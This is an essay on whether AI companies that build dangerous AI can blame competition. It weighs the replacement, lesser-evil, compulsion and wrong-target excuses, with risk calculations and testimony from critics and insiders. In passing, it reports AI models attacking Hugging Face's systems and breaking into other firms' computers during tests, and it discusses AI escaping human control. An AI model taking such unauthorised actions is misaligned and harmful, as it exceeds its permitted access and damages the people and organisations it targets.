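# "Hate the player, not the game": does competition excuse companies that build dangerous AI?

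## The saying and the claim it makes about AI companies

"Don't hate the player, hate the game" is an American saying that people use to shift blame from a person to the rules they act under. By this reasoning, fans who dislike it when a footballer leaves a loyal team for a bigger contract should blame the league, because the footballer did not design professional sport.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar defence. Leaders of several of them have publicly warned that the technology might wipe out humanity, yet they keep building it. When people ask why, a common answer is that a competitor would build it if they stopped. That answer relies on a general claim, the competition excuse: an AI developer is blameless, or less to blame, because its rivals would act the same way. An engineer deciding whether to work for such a company has to judge that claim, and so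 does a legislator deciding whether to punish one.

### Where the saying comes from, and its reversal

The oldest known example of the saying in print comes from football. *The Dictionary of Modern Proverbs* (Doyle, Mieder and Shapiro, 2012) cites the Chicago Sun-Times of 12 March 1992, which quoted the player Sean Gilbert as saying, "Hate the game, don't hate the player." The dictionary's next example, from a 1998 magazine profile of the entertainer Jamie Foxx, puts the player first, as people do today. The saying may be older than these examples, because sayings usually circulate in speech before anyone prints them.

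By then, "player" had a second meaning. O'Toole (2025), in *Antedating of "Playa"*, quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's 1968 example, a slang list that defines a player as someone who goes out with many members of the opposite sex. Hip-hop spread that meaning. The music historian Marcus Reeves told KCUR (2011), a Kansas City radio station, that the modern word "hater" descends from the late-1990s phrase "player hater". The rapper Ice-T released a single titled "Don't Hate the Playa" in 1999. The lexicographer Jonathan Lighter (2014), in *Don't hate. Appreciate!*, recalls "playa-hata" mostly as an insult for women who frowned on womanizers.

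So the saying can be used both to excuse the player and to dismiss anyone who complains as a "hater", someone whose objection is only resentment. The two meanings also differ in whether everyone involved agreed to play, which matters for AI. Everyone on a football field did, but a woman deceived by a womanizer may not have known there was a game. "Hate the game" is easiest to accept when the only people who get hurt are other players. Most people who would be harmed by an AI disaster are in the woman's position, since they never entered the race between the companies.

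Critics of AI companies reverse the saying "Don't hate the player, hate the game," which excuses the company, into "Hate the player, not the game," which accuses it. Doyle and his co-editors call this kind of reversal a counter-proverb, meaning a flat denial of what a proverb asserts, made without any joke. Their example is "One rotten apple does not spoil the whole barrel." The reversed line, as applied to AI, has no established author.

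People who fear AI can accept either saying. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a ban on AI far smarter than people, is among the industry's best-known critics and calls what the companies are doing very reckless. Yet he agreed with the ordinary saying when he told a hearing of the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, "I don't blame the companies" (*Evidence*, 2026). He blamed the lack of proper incentives, and he expected the same firms to compete over safety once a law made it a condition of selling anything.

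Others do blame the players. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* calls the people who promote, develop and impose the technology "the culprits". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects to the "eccentric way this small group of companies" pursues AI progress, not to the progress itself. His position is close to a pure form of the reversed saying, because he would keep the game and change how these particular players behave.

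### The companies and their reasons

A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models of its time. The leading three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, the chief executives of all three signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of their leaders had given stronger warnings years earlier. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before he co-founded OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction within a year of AI reaching roughly human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

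Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told the same House of Commons committee that companies are racing to build AI that can replace human workers across the economy. Two heads of AI companies had said at Davos a few weeks earlier that they would like to slow down, but each company expects to lose if it slows down and the others don't. Each therefore concludes that somebody will build this AI and that "it might as well be them." Aguirre compared this with the nuclear arms race, which left the world with 70,000 warheads, and he thought that only governments could stop it. However, Ethics Unwrapped points out that American politicians hesitate to restrain American firms for fear of losing to China.

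The plainest account of the motive came from David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal and testified at that hearing on 2 February 2026. Luc Thériault, a member of parliament, had asked what to make of companies that warn about their own products and develop them anyway. Krueger rejected the theory that the warnings are a publicity stunt, since such worries are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Then he listed what drives the companies:

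- the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will";
- the desire to make a great deal of money;
- for some people in the industry, the wish to see AI take humanity's place as the next stage of evolution.

Krueger is outside the companies, but he is not neutral. He initiated the 2023 statement, and he wants the world to stop making the chips that advanced AI runs on. Still, people inside have described much the same mixture. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post quoted by TheWrap that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", while many at OpenAI have not taken them to heart. Ethics Unwrapped repeats a story about a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. When someone asked how he could go on helping to build it, he said that in the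 meantime he got to have a nice house and car.

Only one of the motives on Krueger's list involves rivals, but the others don't necessarily invalidate the excuse. A company that builds AI mainly for the money can still say, perhaps truthfully, that the world would be no safer if it stopped. But the other motives cast doubt on whether it would stop if its rivals did. A company motivated by money might lobby against a treaty that bound everyone, which a company that built AI only because of its rivals would welcome.

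### The argument in four steps

Written out, the competition excuse runs as follows.

1. Building the most capable AI is dangerous. (Factual)
2. If this company did not build it, a rival would. (Factual)
3. So this company's abstaining would change nothing. (Factual)
4. So this company is not to blame for building it. (Moral)

Companies that blame competition are making an unusual defence, because they grant that what they are doing is dangerous. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, and a developer who thinks AI is safe doesn't need the competition excuse. A company's blame may depend more on what it believes about the danger than on whether the danger is real. Someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's head has done wrong even if the gun turns out to be empty. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he still faults the companies,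 partly because some Anthropic employees seemed to him willing to risk mass death for their vision.

The claim that a rival would build it anyway is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a woman forgets to post a birthday card on Monday, and the postal workers then strike all week. The card would have arrived late even if she had remembered, and the evidence for this is good because everybody can see the strike. A company that has never stopped building has no such evidence about what its rivals would do if it stopped, so it has to infer this from their money, skill and intentions. Krueger told the committee that the main argument in the United States against stopping is an international version of the claim, that China would go ahead. He called this false because governments could cut off everyone's supply of the chips, which very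 few firms can make. That answers the charge that the race as a whole is inevitable, but it does not show that one company stopping alone, with the chips still on sale, would slow anybody down.

Abstaining may change the danger even if a rival would step in. Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe if the company builds, *r* the chance that a rival takes its place if it does not, and *k* the chance of catastrophe if that rival builds. By abstaining, the company changes the danger from *h* to *r* × *k*. The two are equal if the rival is certain to step in and is exactly as dangerous, but those are strong assumptions. Aguirre told the committee that many of the people building these systems put the risk at 10% to 20%. If the risk is 10% for either company and the rival is 90% likely to step in, abstaining lowers the danger from 10% to 9%. The catastrophe here is the death of everyone, so with eight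 billion people alive, that one-point reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation.

The same calculation can also count against abstaining. If the rival is more careless, with a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the danger rises to 13.5% when the careful company leaves. These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation treats the companies as if they took turns, though several build at once and each may add to the danger. But it does show how much the argument set out above depends on the claim that abstaining would change nothing. A defender who can show only that it would change little has a weaker argument, and one who thinks it would make matters worse is making a different argument.

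The appeal to rivals is also partly circular. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines companies that race to build working copies of human brains and mistreat the copies to stay ahead. If every company reasons that it must do this because the others will, together they create the competition each of them fears. If they all refused, the pressure would ease and each would have less reason to give in to it. The same holds for AI companies in general. Each can be right that the others will go ahead, and a company that refuses alone may still lose. But the others go ahead partly because they reason the same way about it, so a company cannot describe the race as something it has no part in causing. This applies most to the company in the lead, and the paper accordingly places a special burden on it.

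### From "it changes nothing" to "we are not to blame"

Facts about rivals can't establish the last step alone. The company also needs a moral principle, something like "nobody is to blame for doing what would have happened without them." People who use the competition excuse seldom state this principle, but someone who rejects it could accept every factual claim and still reject the conclusion.

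It also matters whether the company is offering a justification or an excuse, a distinction that moral philosophers and criminal lawyers draw. To justify an act is to claim that it was right. For example, a passer-by who smashes a car window to free a toddler on a hot day has damaged someone's property but has nothing to apologise for. To excuse an act is to admit that it was wrong but deny that the agent is to blame. For example, a waiter should not serve peanuts to a customer with an allergy, but is not at fault for doing so if the supplier mislabelled the sauce.

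An excuse can reduce blame without removing it. If the label was correct but the waiter didn't read it because the kitchen was in chaos, he is still to blame, though less than if he had had plenty of time. Commercial pressure might likewise make an AI company less to blame. The competition excuse therefore includes both the claim that a company is blameless and the weaker claim that it is less to blame, which is much easier to defend.

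The two kinds of defence call for different responses from everyone else. Nobody should stop the passer-by from breaking the window, but anyone who knows what is in the sauce should stop the waiter, however innocent he is. If competition merely excuses the AI companies, what they are doing is still wrong, and governments have as much reason to prevent it as they would if the companies were guilty. Tegmark can therefore consistently decline to blame the companies and still want the law to stop them. But if competition justifies what they do, a government that stops the most careful company may be making a mistake.

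People at the companies do not always keep the two apart. Coxon's description of Anthropic contains both. Coxon says its staff are "locked in a race", which sounds like an excuse that the pressure leaves them little choice. But Coxon adds that they believe "no one else will act responsibly" and that they must therefore do it themselves. People who believe that think they are doing the right thing, so they are not asking for forgiveness.

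## Which version of the excuse is being made

In Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff are both "locked in a race" and convinced that nobody else would run it responsibly. A company could have good grounds for one of those defences and none for the other. People who point to competition may mean any of four things:

1. Somebody will build this AI whatever we do, so it makes no difference that we build it (the replacement excuse).
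2. Somebody less careful would lead if we stopped, so it is better that we build it (the lesser-evil argument).
3. Our investors, the market or a rival country leave us no choice (compulsion).
4. Any company would do the same under the present rules, so blaming us is wasted effort and only new rules will help (the wrong-target argument).

Evidence for one version of the excuse can count against another. A company that proves its rivals are reckless strengthens the lesser-evil argument, but it can no longer use the replacement excuse, because it has shown that it matters who builds the AI.

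### "It's happening anyway"

The replacement excuse works only if a rival is certain to step in and would be exactly as dangerous as the company. It also depends on the moral principle that nobody is to blame for what would have happened anyway.

Sam Altman came close to this version in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, months before the two helped to found OpenAI. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, compiled largely from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it earned what they might at a start-up.

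Altman assumed that somebody would build AI, but he also thought it mattered who did. Otherwise he would have had no reason to compete with Google. He was making the lesser-evil argument, but he did not explain what Google would do worse.

Someone who sincerely believes that their part makes no difference still has to explain why they take part. The replacement excuse can remove an objection to building AI, but it doesn't give a reason to build it, so the reason must be something else, such as the pay or the interest of the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, gives an example of a bad justification in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025): other people will build it anyway, "and I want to be part of the action."

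The excuse is more plausible for one employee than for a whole company. An engineer who turns down a job at OpenAI leaves a vacancy that other qualified people want, whereas few organisations have the money and chips to replace OpenAI itself. Coxon seems to have had employees in mind. He ended his post, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length, by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

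### "Better us than them"

Anthropic is the company people most often connect with the lesser-evil argument. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) notes that its founders came from OpenAI and that it has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since. But in its early years, Anthropic justified working at the frontier mainly by the need for access to large models, rather than by the actions of rivals. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that the company expected some of the most serious dangers to appear only in systems close to human ability. It adds that some safety methods work only on large models, and that only experiments on such models could produce convincing evidence that they were dangerous.

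Anthropic admitted that safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

This reasoning doesn't involve a worse rival, but it still depends on others building AI. If nobody else were going to make systems close to human ability, nobody would need to study the dangers that appear only in such systems. By January 2026, Anthropic was openly describing its strategy as a gamble that taking part in AI development, and trying to shape it for the better, will do more good than staying out. It does so in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

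In an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky described three ways a company could shape AI by building it. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works on risk planning at Anthropic. A leading company, he said, can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can attract staff through its reputation for responsibility, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too. And it can study its own powerful models and publish what it finds. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and he told the interviewer he was "not exactly a neutral party."

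Karnofsky also responded to people who think working at an AI company is wrong in itself. In his view, they imagine a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. He agrees that in such cases, such as littering, you should refrain if the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do refrained. But he doesn't think the AI industry fits this description, because too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. In his analogy, a person in the wilderness who tries to kill the tigers attacking him has not "defected" against them.

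An essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gives this picture some support. Platformer quotes him as writing in August 2026 that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to destroy most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future." Someone so puzzled by this pessimism is unlikely to stop because a more pessimistic company has stopped. That doesn't show that his company's AI would be more dangerous, though, which the lesser-evil argument also requires. The comparison to shooting at tigers is also flattering, because a company that joins the race is building another of the things it fears.

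It can therefore be a mistake to picture the careful company as taking a careless one's place. Usually it joins the others, and the danger it adds has to be set against any good it does. Let *q* be the chance that the other companies cause a catastrophe if the careful one stays out, and *q′* the chance that they cause one after it has joined and influenced them. Let *c* be the chance that the careful company causes one itself. If these risks are independent, joining makes the world safer only when

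(1 − *c*)(1 − *q′*) > 1 − *q*.

Suppose the others pose a 20% risk by themselves and the careful company poses 5%. Then *q′* has to fall below about 15.8%, which means the careful company must cut the danger from everyone else by about a fifth just to cancel the danger it adds. If its presence makes them hurry, it must offset that too. The numbers are invented, but the company has to make some such reduction, so being safer than its rivals is not enough.

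Carlsmith tried to make this comparison in words. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of AI far beyond human ability do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that "the only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He judged Anthropic's effect on the world good on balance, partly because he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he pointed out that a fair version of this thought experiment must include what Anthropic's staff would do instead. He was less sure of his answer than he wanted to be.

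He also argued that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, a particular person's work there could still do good, and he gave his colleague Evan Hubinger as an example. An employee can thus make a lesser-evil argument for their own work without accepting the company's. This argument works better for someone who studies how to make models safe than for someone whose job is to make them more powerful.

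Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that one company's restraint might have encouraged restraint in the others in 2019, when there were only a few serious companies and their leaders worried more about the danger. Karnofsky partly agreed, but doubted that the slowdown would have been large or very useful. If Wiblin is right, the lesser-evil argument has become truer partly because people acted on it. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and then Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Coxon made a similar choice as an employee. CTech reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and within months decided that no company could currently be trusted with such a project.

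Coxon objects that the lesser-evil argument compares only a careful builder with a careless one, when companies and governments could also agree to slow down together. He thought recent accidents, including an attack by AI models on the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, had made agreements between American companies more achievable. He wrote that a company should have "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available" before it rushes to make such AI safe. Carlsmith agrees that collective restraint would be the solution in principle, but he disagrees with Coxon about what to do while nobody has arranged it. He thinks people inside the companies can help bring it about by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

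### Moving from one claim to the other

The lesser-evil argument is that building is a good idea because the rival would be more dangerous. This is a justification, so a company that makes it doesn't need an excuse. The replacement excuse doesn't claim that building is a good idea, only that the rival would be just as dangerous. The two arguments therefore can't both be right about the same rival.

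People can easily switch between these versions of the excuse in an argument. Suppose a company says that it builds AI because it is more careful than its rivals, and then one of its models breaks into another firm's computers during a test. Models from several developers had done this by September 2026, according to Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic. The company might reply that its rivals' models do the same. That may well be true, and it may reduce the company's blame for this accident. But it is also evidence that the company is not much more careful than its rivals, and being more careful was its reason for building AI.

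The replacement excuse allows a company to behave as badly as the rival that would replace it, but the lesser-evil argument requires it to stay better than that rival, by enough to make up for the danger it adds. A company that makes the lesser-evil argument is therefore using its safety record as part of its defence, and critics are entitled to examine that record.

Anthropic's promises about pausing are an example of this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable, used to include a promise to pause if the company thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the company dropped the promise when it overhauled the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers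 could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, agreed, and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had never wanted such policies "to get responsible actors to unilaterally slow down when others won't."

That is the lesser-evil argument, applied to a company's own rules. Karnofsky's critics rightly object that a promise to pause gave outsiders a way to check whether the company was as careful as it claimed, and that without one they have to rely more on its judgement. Karnofsky replies, in part, that the old promise had been distorting that judgement, because declaring a model dangerous would have triggered very burdensome duties and so gave the company a reason not to do it.

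### "We have no choice"

Compulsion is an excuse in the full sense. A bank clerk who hands over the cash at gunpoint does something normally wrong, but nobody blames him because he might have been killed for refusing. For an AI company to use the same excuse, the consequences of refusing would have to be worse than anyone could reasonably ask it to accept, given the harm at stake. The excuse would also be stronger if the company had not knowingly put itself under that pressure.

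In a reply to Coxon, Marks wrote, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said they build it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The first reason supports an excuse of compulsion and the second supports a lesser-evil argument, and a company could have either reason without the other.

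Commercial pressure was certainly strong at the time, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company that gives in to its investors is protecting money and perhaps its own survival, while the harm it says it fears is the death of everyone. The bank clerk does the opposite, giving up money to save a life. As the research group AI Impacts has pointed out, the fact that many companies are hurrying also doesn't show that hurrying is in their own best interest.

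Individual employees can refuse too, though it may cost them money. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably afford to leave, but he decided to accept shares for the time being and admitted that they could bias him when safety conflicted with the company's commercial success. An employee under that sort of pressure may be less to blame for staying silent, but is not in the position of the clerk.

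### "Blame the rules"

The best-known description of a game that every player loses is *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander uses Moloch, a god in the Bible who demands child sacrifice, to stand for competition that drives people to give up the things they value. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their own profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if every farmer runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste. One farmer does this, the rest copy him, and the profits disappear again.

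None of the farmers wanted a filthy lake, and a law that made everyone run a filter would clean it, while scolding one farmer would not. People who make the wrong-target argument see AI companies the same way. Tegmark came close to making this argument when he told the Canadian committee that he did not blame the companies and wanted a law that bound them all.

Alexander's farmers are not harmless, however. The one who switches off his filter costs the other 999 farmers $999 a month between them, in order to save himself $300. His choice makes a real difference to other people, so the replacement excuse does not cover him. What the story supports is that blaming him will not solve the problem, which is a claim about the usefulness of blame. He can deserve blame that does no good, just as a parent can decide that there's no point in shouting at a child who has plainly misbehaved. (Alexander's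 own hope of escape from such traps was a superintelligence that would protect human values from competition, which is hardly a reason to stop building one.)

The wrong-target argument excuses a company only if the company has little say over the rules. AI companies have a good deal of say, unlike a footballer, who has almost none. Platformer observed that the policies Zuckerberg proposed in his August essay, such as quicker approval for data centres, closely matched Meta's commercial interests. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that his company and other safety advocates had concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, which he wrote were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible." It is fair to ask whether a company sought too little because of politics or because stricter rules would have cost it money.

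Some people at the companies do want stricter rules. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Transformer that the company had hoped its original promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but they had not. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that nobody could be confident of safety until everyone had to obey the same rules. On his view of the industry, those rules would have to be enforced. Alexander's farmers might welcome a filter law because each of them is better off with it, but a developer who sees no danger would have to be made to obey.

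### What the defenders admit

Some of the industry's defenders cite competition without claiming to be blameless, though critics often describe the argument that way. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic writes that competition and lack of time shape its work, and that a wiser civilisation would probably approach AI with more caution. It then adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless", which is inconsistent with pleading that it had no choice.

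The sentence is not an admission of wrongdoing either. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient takes full responsibility for the operation and denies that it was wrong. Anyone who offers a justification can do the same, and a company's words commit it to little unless somebody can hold it to them. Karnofsky likewise took "significant responsibility" for the weaker policy on pausing, a change he thought right and was pleased with.

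Carlsmith goes further. He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause or help cause that outcome. He wrote that everyone who works there should face this directly. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated world would forbid every company, Anthropic included, to attempt superintelligence at present. He also foresees that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. None of this shows that he was right to join, but it contradicts the accusation that he uses his employer's rivals as an excuse.

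The replacement excuse requires that stopping alone would change nothing, and Anthropic's defenders don't generally claim that either. Karnofsky expects that it would slow progress a little, and he can imagine a future in which a pause by one company is the best way to raise the alarm. According to Fudan University, when Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause in 2026, it argued that a single company's pause would accomplish much less.

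Coxon's description of the staff at the two companies fits this only in part. He said Anthropic's staff believe that no one else will act responsibly, which is the lesser-evil argument. That fits poorly with his closing line about "it's happening anyway", where he attacks the replacement excuse. If many people at OpenAI have not taken the danger to heart, as he thought, they can't make the lesser-evil argument, because they have never weighed one danger against another. They might say they did not understand the danger, but that is a different excuse, and a poor one given that their chief executive has been warning about it since 2015.

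Coxon's evidence has limits. He had spent three years in the industry but only about four months at Anthropic, and he was reporting what a large number of other people believed. Two senior colleagues, Marks and Hubinger, backed up parts of his account. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI reliably act as its makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Some readers also misdescribed what Coxon had said. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

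METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with Karnofsky in 2023 on the idea behind policies like Anthropic's. It foresaw that a company might break its own safety limits because its rivals had not slowed down, and it proposed how such a company should make the lesser-evil argument in public. The company should first try everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. If it then went ahead, it should tell its employees, its board and the government that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording assumed too sharp a line between safe and unsafe, because a company may spend years unable to prove either.

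## Checking whether a rival would really do the same

A company that points to its rivals is making a prediction about them. "Someone else would do it" sounds like a single claim, but it can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it is easier to check as four questions:

1. Would anyone take the company's place?
2. How soon?
3. How dangerous would the replacement be, compared with the company?
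4. Would other companies act differently after seeing it stop?

The replacement excuse holds only if a rival would certainly step in, do so at once and be just as dangerous, and if nobody else would react. A barman who refuses to serve a man holding car keys can be fairly sure that another pub would serve him. But that pub may be twenty minutes' walk away, and its barman may pour smaller measures or ask why the man left the first pub.

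Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." That may be true if every American company stopped. If only Anthropic stopped, the companies best placed to fill the gap would be American ones, such as OpenAI and Google. This fits Amodei's own estimate, in a November passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's defence therefore has to rest mainly on what its American rivals would do, and American law can regulate them as easily as it can regulate Anthropic.

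### Replaceability in career advice

Philosophers developed much of the reasoning about replacement to help people choose a job. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. Such jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turned hers down, a slightly less able doctor would take it and save nine. By accepting it, she saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill uses this to argue that Sophie might do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away most of her salary, because whoever took that job in her place would probably keep the money.

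He then applied the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates her pay. Somebody else would have done the job and caused at least as much pollution, so nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people who receive her donations are better off. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

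This does not justify taking harmful jobs in general. MacAskill set aside work such as contract killing, and he noted that replacement can be much more complicated in practice. Sophie and Schindler also did good that their replacements would not have done, unlike an AI researcher who works at full speed and spends the salary on a house.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, later became wary of the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument and had used it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. If it does find someone, that person is usually less good at the work. Whoever would have taken the job is also free to do something else, which has its own effects. Even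 if replacement cancels half of a person's impact, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm."

The excuse that someone else would do the same is weaker for talented people in dangerous industries, because the best candidate for a harmful job does more harm than the second-best would have. The same applies to an AI company that boasts of having the world's best researchers. The better they are, the less plausible it is that a rival could do their work just as quickly.

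80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the textbook model of supply and demand to estimate how complete replacement is. When one more person looks for work in a field, wages there fall slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, while some other workers leave for better pay elsewhere. On average, the newcomer therefore adds between zero and one job, or half a job if employers and workers are equally sensitive to wages.

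The number of workers that one extra applicant adds varies a good deal between fields. Where the number of places is fixed, as in medical schools, an extra applicant adds no doctors. The figure is probably below a half in banking, where people can easily move to other work, and probably above a half in charities, whose workers care about the cause. It may be close to one in very specialised jobs. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a typical range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a comment on Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

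Leading AI researchers probably belong near the specialised end, because few people can do what they do. The answer is less clear for a whole company. If Anthropic closed, rivals would probably take over most of its computing power, because the supply of advanced chips is limited, much as the next applicant takes a place at medical school. Some of its staff would join rivals, but others came because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and might leave the industry.

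### An example with five companies

Suppose five companies are building advanced AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 22.6%.

Now one company stops. If nobody replaces it, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If a more careless company with an 8% risk takes its place, the total rises to 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.92), or 25.1%. Let *p* be the chance that the careless company steps in. Stopping lowers the total risk only if

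*p* × 8% < 5%,

which means that *p* has to be below 62.5%. The other four companies drop out of this comparison because they are equally dangerous either way. The break-even point is simply the company's own risk divided by its replacement's.

If the replacement is no more dangerous than the company, the break-even point is 100%, and stopping can't make matters worse. If the replacement is four times as dangerous, the break-even point is 25%. A company making this calculation about itself has to estimate both risks, and it has an obvious interest in rating its own low and its rival's high.

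The calculation so far assumes that the replacement arrives immediately. If the careless company needed three years to catch up, and safety research during those years reduced its risk from 8% to 5%, stopping would do no harm even if replacement were certain.

It also assumes that the other four companies carry on as before. Suppose the careless company certainly steps in, but the departure worries the remaining four into taking more care. If each cuts its risk from 5% to below about 4.2%, the world is safer than before. Suppose instead that nobody replaces the departing company, but the remaining four buy its chips, hire its staff and hurry. Then stopping makes the world less safe if each of them poses a risk above about 6.2%.

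#### When the companies share a danger

AI companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so a flaw that lets one company's AI escape human control may well be present in the others' AI too. The convenient assumption that their risks are independent may therefore be wrong. Suppose there is some chance of a shared flaw that would cause a catastrophe whichever company built the AI, and that each company's own mistakes raise its total risk to 5%, or to 8% for a careless company that takes another's place.

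| Chance of a shared flaw | All five build | One stops, nobody replaces it | One stops, careless company replaces it | Stopping lowers the risk if the chance of replacement is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.6% | 18.5% | 25.1% | below 62.5% |
| 3% | 12.6% | 10.8% | 15.4% | below 40% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | never low enough |

The more of the danger the companies share, the less any one of them can reduce it by leaving. The replacement excuse is most accurate in the bottom row, where one company's departure achieves nothing because the other four would still build AI with the same flaw. But if all five stopped and nobody replaced them, the risk would be zero in every row. A company that cites the shared danger as a reason not to stop alone therefore has an equally good reason to want everyone to stop.

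The risks might also be linked because only the first company to build AI far beyond human ability matters. RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic on this basis in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds such AI quickly, but only about 60% when anyone else does, then it's a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

On those figures, the danger is 20% if Anthropic builds it and 40% if someone else does, so stopping would make sense only if the chance of someone else building it were below a half. But this assumes that Anthropic would win the race if it stayed in. If it had a one-in-five chance of being first, and somebody was certain to build it, taking part would lower the danger only from 40% to 36%, and a little extra haste among its rivals could cancel that.

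### Whether other companies would react

No one can calculate how rivals would respond. Users of LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated AI risk, have argued at length over whether Anthropic's exit would change anything. Some thought the other companies would carry on much as before. One participant, who had stopped trying to make AI more capable about ten years earlier, still could not tell what difference this had made. Quitting may have delayed a few good ideas, or the participant might have executed them badly anyway.

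An opponent replied that closing a multi-billion-dollar business over the threat of extinction would be almost unheard of. The opponent argued that doing so would make the public take the threat more seriously and would frighten people, including employees of the other companies and their friends.

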